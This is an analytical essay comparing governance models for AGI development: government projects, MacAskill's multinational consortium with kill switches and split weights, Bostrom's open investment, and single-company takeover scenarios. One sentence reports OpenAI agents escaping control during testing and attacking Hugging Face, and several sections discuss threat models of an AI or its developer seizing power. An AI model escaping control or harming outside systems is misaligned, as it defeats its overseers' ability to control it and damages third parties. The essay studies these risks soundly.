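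A government stake in AI companies could also weaken safety rules. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as an investor partly to insure themselves against regulation. A Treasury that earned money from each new model would have a reason to allow its release.

### Can the lab still refuse?

Whatever the ownership, a lab has become a government project in practice when its managers can no longer refuse an order about the most capable AI. Five signs would suggest that a lab has reached this point:

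- Refusing would ruin the company, and not merely cost it a contract.
- The lab needs an official's consent to release a model or keep selling it.
- The government can run the model on its own computers and remove its restrictions without the lab's help.
- Officials can choose the lab's leaders or veto their decisions.
- The lab can't challenge an order in court before it takes effect, or can't tell anyone about it.

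The third sign is almost enough by itself to show that a lab has become a government project, because a government with an unrestricted copy of the lab's model doesn't need the lab's cooperation to use it. Each of the other signs alone leaves the lab some room to resist.

As of early December 2026, the first sign was absent. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost defence work and still went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was still a risk because it wouldn't allow uses such as weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other labs may be less able to afford a refusal, and a ban covering all of a contractor's business, not only its defence work, would cost far more.

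The labs have lost the most control over releasing their models. Officials kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days and can reimpose controls. However, nobody outside the negotiations knows what would have happened if Anthropic had rejected the conditions or OpenAI had ignored the White House's request.

There is little evidence on the third sign. The dropped claim that Anthropic could alter its military model suggests that the company cannot change the government's copy. The Pentagon reportedly kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. But a model can still refuse requests that its developer trained it to refuse, and no public evidence shows whether the government can retrain its copy. The contracts of the labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms would be more informative than Anthropic's case, because their models may have fewer restrictions to remove.

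There is no public sign that officials choose any lab's leaders. The California judge temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's orders in late March, a few weeks after Anthropic sued, but her final judgment took almost six months. The export order ended before any court ruled on it. An order that stayed classified would leave even less evidence. The labs still look like private companies under heavy pressure, not yet parts of a government project. That assessment would change if officials obtained golden shares, used the Defense Production Act to compel changes to a model, or held weights they could retrain.

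### Small safety gains and more control for the President

The 2026 measures improved safety slightly. Early government access could reveal dangerous abilities before criminals find them, and Anthropic reportedly added a safeguard to Fable 5 before the controls ended. But controls on release don't cover training or internal testing, where OpenAI's agents escaped control and attacked Hugging Face. They also leave several companies racing each other. The delay lasted only 18 days, while safety researchers want months, and it applied to one company.

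The dispute over Claude did nothing for safety in this sense, because the Pentagon punished a developer for restricting its model. It also showed how little one company's refusal can block. Suppose five companies could carry out an improper order, and each would refuse with probability 0.7. The President needs only one to agree, and if the companies decide independently, all five refuse only 17% of the time. If seeing a rival lose its defence work lowers each company's probability of refusing to 0.5, all five refuse 3% of the time. The probabilities are invented, but the example suggests that having several labs protects the public mainly because the ones that refuse can speak out and still have comparable AI of their own.

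Almost all of the new control went to the executive branch through letters, requests and designations. Congress wrote none of these measures for frontier AI, although Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Congress could keep much of the safety benefit by replacing the improvised controls with testing rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, limit how long officials can delay a model, and let courts quickly review their decisions. Military buyers should have no part in enforcing those rules, since a lab that refused an order from the Pentagon would otherwise have reason to fear that its next release would be delayed.

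## Assessing a multinational consortium

A US government project would answer to one president. A consortium would also involve the leaders of other states, whom that president can't dismiss. How much protection they provide depends on which decisions they vote on and whether they can enforce a vote against the host country. No consortium has tried to build AGI, so the evidence comes from treaty texts, the history of two international organisations and untested proposals.

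### CERN and Intelsat

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most commonly cited model for a multinational consortium. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote, although members pay according to their national income. A simple majority settles most questions. Appointing or dismissing the director-general requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new state requires all of them. Staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN must publish its results and may not do military work.

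An AGI project could copy the rule about staff, but the other rules fit badly. Publishing everything would give the AI to anyone with enough chips. A ban on military work is hard to apply to a general-purpose system, because a model that can plan a company's deliveries can also plan an army's. Equal votes would let small allies outvote the country where most of the leading labs are.

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's proposal, sold a service. It came together quickly, according to MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). President Kennedy promised a global satellite system in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race, influence in developing countries, and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would mainly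 have served rich countries.

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with 15 directors, three of whom the President appointed. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement to build a shared satellite network. Comsat managed the network for all the members and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent.

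| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | Fit with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Published research | A paid service | Closer to Intelsat, since most uses would be commercial |
| Votes | One per state | In proportion to expected use | Washington would probably insist on weighted votes |
| Who does the work | The laboratory's own staff | Contractors, under an American manager | Contracts suit an industry of private labs |
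| Technical information | Open to everyone | Free to all members | Neither, because the weights must stay secret |
| Military use | Forbidden | Armed forces built separate systems | Neither, because one model can serve both purposes |

Intelsat's members also had a physical check on the United States, because a satellite could connect a country only if that country built or allowed a ground station. A country can run an AI model on its own territory without other countries' consent, so partners in an AGI project would have to create an equivalent check.

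### What the 1964 rules let the United States do

Each member's share of the votes equalled its share of the costs, which negotiators based on estimates of its long-distance telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, and the European members had about 31%.

The governing committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone as long as members with another 8.5 points of the vote attended. On 14 important matters, the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points, which came to 72.6 points. The other members had only 39.9 points between them, so nothing could pass against American wishes.

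Suppose the United States wanted to sign a contract that every European member opposed. With Canada, Japan and Australia, it had 68.6 points, four short of the requirement. But if the committee had not approved the contract after 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, and the four countries had exactly enough points to approve it.

After a two-month wait, the United States could choose the satellites for the first global system and settle budgets, contracts and launches without European votes, as long as all three of its other partners voted with it. However long it waited, it still needed European votes on several other matters, including the charge for using the satellites, the terms on which new members joined and Comsat's pay as manager.

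Europe's position was weaker than its 31% of the votes suggests. If Canada, Japan and Australia voted with the United States, it needed only four more points from Europe. One of the larger European countries could supply them, and Britain had insisted that European members be free to vote separately. New members could weaken Europe further, because once they held about 4.4% of the votes, they could combine with Canada, Japan and Australia to give the United States the 12.5 points it needed on any matter.

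The agreement let new members take up to 17% of the votes and reduced everyone else's share in proportion. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. The figures don't quite agree, because cutting a starting share of 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, too little for the United States to carry ordinary votes alone. Other histories give a starting share of 61%, which leaves 50.6%.

In practice the committee decided most matters unanimously, but the voting rules still gave members a reason to compromise, since everyone knew who would win a vote. The rules were temporary, and the permanent agreement that replaced them in 1973 was less favourable to the United States.

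### MacAskill's proposal

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts these rules to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip manufacturing. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its central role in chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still buy a stake.

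The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, half split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies and individuals would have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include what aims the AI should have, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

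The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

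Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. MacAskill's draft treaty limits outside training runs to 10^27 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and lets the project approve larger runs under supervision. Non-member countries that respected the limit would get cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

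### Who could pass or block a major decision

The draft treaty differs from the summary of the proposal it accompanies. It includes the two-thirds vote but omits the kill switches, the split weights and the rule that six founders must agree.

The number of shares needed for two-thirds of the votes also depends on how many shares carry votes. The proposal doesn't settle whether the 10% for countries outside the project would carry votes. The 23% would be sold gradually, partly to companies that can't vote.

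| Shares that carry votes | Two-thirds of those votes | What the United States needs beyond its own 52 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| 90%, if the 10% for outside countries doesn't vote | 60 | 8 |
| 67%, if only the founders vote | 44.7 | Nothing |

If every share votes, the nine founders' 67% of the equity is just enough to pass a major decision. If only the founders vote, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes, so under the draft treaty it could choose the AI's aims, release the weights and amend the treaty by itself. It would keep that power until voters outside the founding group held 11% of the equity. The eight other founders, with 15%, could never block a major decision without outside help.

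The rule that six founders must agree would let any four of the eight allies block a major decision, however the shares were divided. The United States would need the support of five allies to pass one.

Suppose the President wanted approval for an abuse, and each ally would agree with probability 0.3, the figure used earlier for six gatekeepers inside a project. If they decided independently, there would be a 6% chance that at least five of the eight agreed. But most of these allies depend on the United States for their defence. If American pressure raised each ally's probability to 0.5, that chance would rise to 36%.

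These odds apply only to decisions that reach a vote. MacAskill's lists of major decisions omit who runs the project, when a training run starts and how staff use a model before its release. A simple majority, and therefore the United States, would probably settle all three. That leaves open the route that most worries Davidson and his co-authors, in which a few people with exclusive access use the AI themselves. The treaty would need to define internal use as deployment and specify who decides whether a question is major. Intelsat's later agreement let its board overrule the chairman on a similar question by a two-thirds vote.

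One item on the draft treaty's list does address this danger by having members vote on limits to what the AI's rules may contain. MacAskill suggests that these limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Partner states would need their own experts inside the project to check that the developers comply.

### If the host state breaks the agreement

MacAskill intends the split weights and kill switches for a case where the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI.

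Splitting the weights would rely on a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a digital key into nine pieces so that any six can rebuild it but five reveal nothing. This protects a stored model well. But chips must work on the weights to run a model, so once six founders have unlocked it, usable copies exist wherever it runs, including in the American data centres. The lock therefore mainly protects a finished model that the founders haven't yet agreed to use. Special hardware could keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip, but American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the partners would have to inspect the designs.

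A kill switch works only if its signal arrives. A host that had planned a seizure could cut the cables first or replace the equipment that receives the signal. Machines that stop unless every founding government renews its permission, perhaps once a week, would be safer, because cutting the cables would shut them down. But any one of the nine governments could then stop the project to win an unrelated dispute, and a hacker could stop it by blocking one government's signal.

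In a footnote to the version Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse kill switches. He offers an alternative, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if others broke the agreement. If the other founders did so, the United States would lose their chips but keep its own. With half the chips in a project whose training runs were three to ten times larger than normal, it would still have 1.5 to five times the computing power of an ordinary leading developer.

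The host would also have legal power over the contractor. An export order like the one that made Anthropic switch off its newest models in June 2026 could shut out the partner states' staff within a day. To prevent this, Congress would have to exempt the project from export controls, and a later Congress could repeal the exemption.

The allies could respond to a seizure by withholding chipmaking equipment, but chips already in the data centres would keep working for years. This threat is strong before AGI exists, when the United States still needs more chips, and much weaker afterwards. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

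The safeguards would still make abuse harder to hide. A president can misuse a national project in secret, but seizing a consortium's data centres would require expelling foreign staff and breaking a treaty in public. This would give American courts, legislators and officers a warning they might not otherwise get. The warning would help less the sooner the seized AI became powerful enough to make their resistance useless.

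### A wider monopoly and a narrower one

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a stricter arrangement in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing. Cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would enforce the ban. Members would also track advanced chips and deny them to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

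The consortium would put safety before speed. Researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to build equally capable versions that they could prove safe. They would move to stronger models only after succeeding. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no internet connection, and its scientists would know only their own part of the work.

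A neutral site would reduce the danger that the host seizes the project, but it could tempt a stronger state to attack. The plan would reduce racing more than MacAskill's because its founders could include both the United States and China. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how members would vote or who would appoint the head, so it is unclear how many people could misuse the only advanced AI in the world. They also don't discuss whether governments would agree to the ban. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the general problem that many plans for international restraint concentrate power, especially if they let safety research continue.

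Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations. Berg and Ho's estimates imply that the largest training run in mid-2025 used about 400 times as much, so the limit would now ban many ordinary commercial models. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower it over time, because better methods let developers build capable models with less computing.

They acknowledge other drawbacks. A single institution might make slower progress on safety than many groups with different approaches, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Safety research could also backfire. If a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller, more predictable model leaked, others might use it to make the largest models more powerful.

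MacAskill has moved the other way. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he argues that a project needs a monopoly only on large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or help create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He singles out AI research because he expects AI that can do it to improve itself very quickly, which would turn a small lead into a decisive one and leave people little time to respond.

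Companies could keep training other large models under supervision, which might include regular tests during training or inspectors on their staff. Governments would use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as systems for forecasting or negotiating agreements. Excluded countries would have less reason to race if they could buy most of what AI offers, and companies would have less reason to resist.

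This would greatly reduce the concentration of power, since several companies would keep strong models and skilled staff. But it depends on separating AI research from other abilities, and one reader of MacAskill's article objected that it would be hard to draw a clear line. MacAskill compares the ban to the law on financial fraud, which works without a complete definition, and thinks severe penalties and close supervision of a handful of companies would be enough. He admits that outsiders might give a permitted model forbidden skills through further training.

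The line looks harder to draw in late 2026. Writing and testing software is a large part of AI research, and coding models are among the labs' main products. Amodei assumes that models already do this work when he proposes a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. A rule about how companies use their models internally may be easier to enforce than a rule about what the models can do, and it wouldn't require a consortium.

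### European plans for a "CERN for AI"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in February 2025 when she announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The largest American clusters were already bigger. In November 2025 the Commission started a separate €107 million pilot, RAISE, to help scientists use AI in their research.

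Both programmes resemble CERN in sharing expensive equipment among researchers from many countries. As the Commission announced them, neither would create a single European lab to build AGI or stop anyone else from training models, so they are not centralized development by the definition used here.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that could act as trusted brokers in a world that the United States and China would otherwise dominate. It cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Airbus is the closer match, because European governments backed it to compete with American manufacturers.

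A successful consortium would add a developer, which might make racing slightly worse but would also create another organisation able to check American AI for hidden loyalties. It could strengthen Europe's position in a negotiation too. MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats allies could use to win a share in an American project.

### Safety, delay and leaks

A consortium would reduce racing among Western companies about as much as a US government project, because most of the leading Western labs are American. Its extra safety gain would come from larger training runs and from partners able to demand a pause. At the fourfold yearly growth that Berg and Ho found, a run three times larger than normal equals nearly ten months of growth, and one ten times larger equals about 20. If computing power accounts for half of progress, as assumed earlier, and rivals didn't react, the lead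 would grow by roughly five to ten months.

The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this in exchange for a developer that can pause and resume its work. Like Hadshar and Davidson, he thinks extra time is most valuable after AGI arrives, when a project could have large numbers of AI researchers work on safety.

Negotiating a consortium could take long enough to cancel its safety gain. Intelsat's agreement took two years from the 1962 act, even with few negotiators and an American government in a hurry. Companies would go on developing AI during similar talks, so the treaty might arrive too late. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of allies that would start with a pilot, expand in light of the results, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. This order would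 let governments find out whether they can run a joint lab before they close the alternatives, but the full safety gain would not come until the partnership had absorbed the remaining projects.

International organisations can also be slow once they exist. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models, reports a survey in which about 1,000 delegates rated organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. ITER, the fusion project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, requires unanimity for its budget and many other matters. It has fallen many years behind its original schedule, though the engineering is extremely difficult. MacAskill's plan mostly avoids this problem by leaving daily decisions to the United States, but as a result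 it does little to restrain the United States on ordinary matters.

More partners also mean more places to steal from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project keeps usable weights in nine countries, and that each site has an independent 3% chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is then 24%, against 3% for a single site. For five separate companies, each with an independent 5% chance, it would be 23%, so spreading the data centres this widely could cancel the security gain from merging.

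Vetting would also be harder, since each government would probably check its own citizens. Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos because American officials relied on British assurances about him. The founders could limit the damage by running the most capable models in two or three countries and letting the other members send inspectors instead of holding copies. They should also leave out Intelsat's rule that gave members free access to all technical information.

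### Why the United States would join

In the 1960s the United States chose a multilateral satellite project without much foreign pressure. Comsat, whose share offering raised $200 million, could have built the satellites alone. But imposing a system would have won the United States little goodwill, and other countries had to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations.

The United States has different reasons to want partners in AI. It depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips, and many leading researchers are foreign. MacAskill adds that partners would share the costs, and that some researchers who would refuse to join a purely American project might join an international one. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or bar their citizens from American projects. MacAskill suggests they form a coalition before negotiating, as the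 Europeans did in 1963.

Some of these reasons are weak. The eight allied founders would pay roughly 15% of the cost, and American companies have had little trouble raising money. The June 2026 order applied to allies as well as rivals, which suggests the administration values control over its most advanced models more than access for its partners.

MacAskill considers two possible attitudes in Washington. If officials expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, cost-sharing matters more, and allies are unlikely to carry out drastic threats. If they expect AI to improve itself explosively, allied threats become more credible and a consortium becomes more likely. He thinks the first attitude is more likely. But the second could instead make a consortium less likely, since a government that expected AGI to decide who dominates the world might be least willing to share it.

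He has become less sure of the whole idea since he wrote the proposal. He now thinks AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may solve more of the alignment problem. Forethought doesn't currently plan to pursue the work further.

A consortium would improve on a US government project if its treaty included the rule that six founders must agree, gave partners control over internal use and set up switches the host couldn't disable. These are the terms the United States has the most reason to reject. Without them, it could run the project much as it would run its own, with eight allies sharing the cost. An assessor should therefore judge the version the United States would sign.

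## Assessing a single private company with a decisive lead

MacAskill's consortium would hire a private company to build AGI. A company could also gain a monopoly without any government's approval, so this assessment starts with how likely that is.

### How long anyone stays ahead

Epoch AI tracked which model scored highest on its index between March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. None of the 17 models that followed it led for as long as 100 days, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

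These figures count models, so the count restarts when a company's new model overtakes its old one. Leads last longer when counted by company. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI led from April to November 2025 with four models in a row, lost first place to Google for three weeks, and then led again until at least June 2026. But its margins were small. In October 2025 its best model was about three months ahead of the nearest rival at the index's usual pace, and Google passed it six weeks later. In June 2026 OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points, about a week of progress and much less than the uncertainty in either score. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leader between companies since GPT-4.

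Other measures also show a close race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of each other in March on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. With a 25-point gap, voters prefer the leading model about 53% of the time. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding test, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but that Google led on a test of office work.

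Open-weight models limit how far ahead of everyone else a company can be. Epoch AI estimated that the best of them lagged the frontier by four months on average between January and May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight index points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

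A decisive lead would probably require AI to do much of the research, and there is little public sign that this has begun to open a gap between the companies. Epoch AI found that the frontier score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If AI-run research were speeding up further AI research, the line should bend upwards. Globaia's latest figure for the frontier, 174, is above what the trend would predict from June's 161, but Epoch adjusts the scale as it adds tests, so the two may not be comparable. The companies also sell their coding models to one another's engineers, which spreads the benefit. None of this evidence covers models that a company uses only internally, where a decisive lead would probably appear first.

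### How a short lead could become a lasting one

Suppose a company's AI doubles its research ability in six months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. All the doublings would then fit into 30 months, after which some physical limit would stop them. Now suppose a rival follows the same path two months behind. The leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's at the start, 2.4 times as capable six months before the limit, and 30 times as capable one month before it. The leader's advantage grows even though the rival stays two months behind, because each month brings more progress than the last.

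The numbers are invented, but the example shows that faster research alone doesn't lengthen a lead, because the rival reaches the same limit two months later. For the lead to last, the leader has to use that time to stop the rival. It might buy the rival, outbid it for chips, hack its systems, or persuade the government to shut it down.

Several things could prevent this. The capability gap would shrink over time if each doubling took longer than the last, which could happen if AI researchers had to wait for scarce chips to run experiments. Rivals could copy the leader by training on its outputs or hiring its staff. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to keep supplying more than one customer. And the leader might not trust its new AI enough to use it against anyone. But keeping its best models private would slow the copying, and the leader could buy chips with revenue it had taken from its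 rivals.

### The argument that ends in a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively argue that the first AGI project, whoever runs it, could become a world government in practice. Their argument has five steps, and each could fail.

1. The project learns to make AGI do what its developers intend. If it can't, the AI might take power and the company would rule nothing.
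2. The project's governing board has the last word on what the AGI is for, including when its written rules are unclear. A law that fixed some of those rules, or outsiders who had to approve changes to them, would break this step.
3. AGI quickly improves itself until it is far beyond human ability. This could fail if progress depends on factories, chips or experiments that take time.
4. The project gains enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine it automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army, disarming other states without bloodshed and preventing rivals from developing similar AI. It would have to do this without depending much on outsiders, and before anyone stopped it.
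5. The project then decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its model weights, but only if it chose to.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of solving alignment, and a 30% chance each that progress comes in a fast and long burst, that the company could manage without outsiders, and that its government fails to stop it. If these are independent, the probability of all four is about 1.6%. They probably aren't, because faster progress leaves a government less time to react and makes outsiders less necessary. If a burst of progress raised the last two chances to 50% and 60%, the combined probability would be 5.4%. These inputs are guesses, but the example shows that the steps can't be treated as independent.

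MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to get to the end of this chain, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to. They also think a company would be the worst kind to get there. If the AGI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy. If it obeyed the company's formal governance, the chief executive might still outwit the board, make a deal with the largest shareholders, or ignore them all once the AGI was working. Even if the rules held, those shareholders would be a tiny part of society. Corporate governance exists to protect investors' money, and nobody has tested it as a way of restraining political power.

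### What the record shows about a company's own checks

The most direct test of whether a board can control an AI company's leadership came at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so, but Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, many of whom stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

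The staff and the main investor overruled the board on the chief executive's behalf, and they might not restrain a chief executive who was making them rich. In an automated lab, a threat by 700 people to resign would have mattered much less, and whoever could give the AI orders would have won. A board that wants to keep its power to dismiss the chief executive therefore needs control of the AI's permissions as well as a majority vote.

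State officials had more lasting influence over OpenAI than critics of its investors did. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of it. The company completed a revised restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also secured a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two boards provide much less oversight than two independent ones would. A company that had never been part of a charity would not have faced this review.

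Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Investors keep some board seats and so have less reason to fight the arrangement, which addresses one weakness of OpenAI's board in 2023. But by Anthropic's account in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Now that the company has sold shares to the public, anyone assessing it should check the charter for the size of that supermajority and for who could assemble it.

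Anthropic's loosening of its pause policy in February 2026 partly tested the Trust. The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trustees, so the Trust either accepted the change or couldn't prevent it. OpenAI's promises have a similar history. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. The team reportedly never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. In April 2025 the company revised its safety framework to let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

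Both companies explained the looser rules partly by what competitors might do. A company with a decisive lead would not have that excuse, so it might be less careless than these cases suggest. But they still show that a company can rewrite any rule it wrote for itself.

Courts are slow, and few people can bring a case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which requires their directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A large investor in Anthropic could easily meet the minimum but would find it harder to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion. A case that took a year would end long after the critical weeks in the example above.

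The remaining check is the state, which MacAskill and Hadshar rely on to stop a company from taking over. The state can do so only if it learns in time what the company is doing.

### Bostrom's case for open investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes keeping AGI development in private companies but opening their ownership to people, funds and governments around the world. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and bind itself not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. He thinks the present industry is already a rough version of this. He offers the model tentatively, so that people can compare it with more radical plans.

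The model works with one company or several, and Bostrom favours neither. In his single-company version, the government could subsidise one firm, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that the firm could buy those competitors. He mentions a possible 20% limit on any one country's stake. Foreign rivals such as China could invest too, which he hopes would slightly weaken their motive to race. As in MacAskill's plan, the firm could spread its data centres across several countries, and a large enough group of governments could switch off the firm's computers if the United States broke its word.

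He compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A US government project would leave out 95.8% of the world's population, which gives a Gini of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal say. He estimates a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. By this measure, open investment is slightly less unequal than a US project, and taxes on the company's profits would spread the money further.

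The comparison is much weaker for control than for money. Bostrom suggests that the company might issue some shares with one vote each and others, perhaps for its founders, with 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. He gives these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely. But founders like such shares, and if a proposal left them in place, a handful of people could control a company owned by thousands of investors.

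Bostrom compares his model with three others.

| Alternative | Why he prefers open investment | What he grants the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The company and the government can each refuse, it needs no huge public budget, and foreigners can own part of it | No advantage that he lists |
| CERN | It is quicker to set up, probably faster at research, and easier to protect from spies | States might give up their own projects more readily for a joint one |
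| Intelsat | Private investors would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, and company law already exists | It might seem more legitimate, and members could avoid US tax on their profits |

Bostrom also argues that American law protects property better than it protects promises to other countries. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, but Congress can't override the Fifth Amendment's right to compensation for taken property, which also covers foreign owners. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the losses of Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War.

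But the Fifth Amendment entitles investors only to money if the government takes their property, and they may want the AI itself. A president who took over the company and paid its shareholders in full would still control the AGI. The government can also take away much of the benefit without taking any property. For example, the export order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models but didn't change who owned its shares.

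On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the paper who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that societies usually don't confiscate gains people made under existing rules, and that governments could still tax them, for example with a higher rate on incomes above a trillion dollars. He accepted that a tax close to 100% would contradict the model.

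Another reader pointed out that insiders can use a company for ends other than profit, such as training its AI to favour them or their politics, and that wide share ownership doesn't prevent this. Bostrom answered that officials and charity managers abuse their positions too, so the reader would need a reason to think companies are worse. He thought the comparison may depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to run each kind of project.

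A third said the plan amounted to letting companies do as they like, with nothing to stop one from trying to take over the world. Bostrom replied that under his model both the company and the government can block a dangerous system, while in a government project only the government can. This is his strongest reply, but it applies only to actions that need both to agree. It doesn't cover what a company does internally without telling the government, which is what MacAskill and Hadshar fear.

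The single-company model also weakens a check it relies on, government intervention. Legal barriers to seizure, data centres abroad and foreign kill switches are meant to make it hard for Washington to take over the company, but they would make it just as hard when Washington had good reason to. Bostrom could meet this objection by letting the government stop the company's work but not take its profits or weights, a distinction his proposal already partly makes. It is doubtful that this distinction would survive an emergency. He concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, and that officials might have to work inside the company or form a partnership with it.

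### Would it use the time, and would it stay private?

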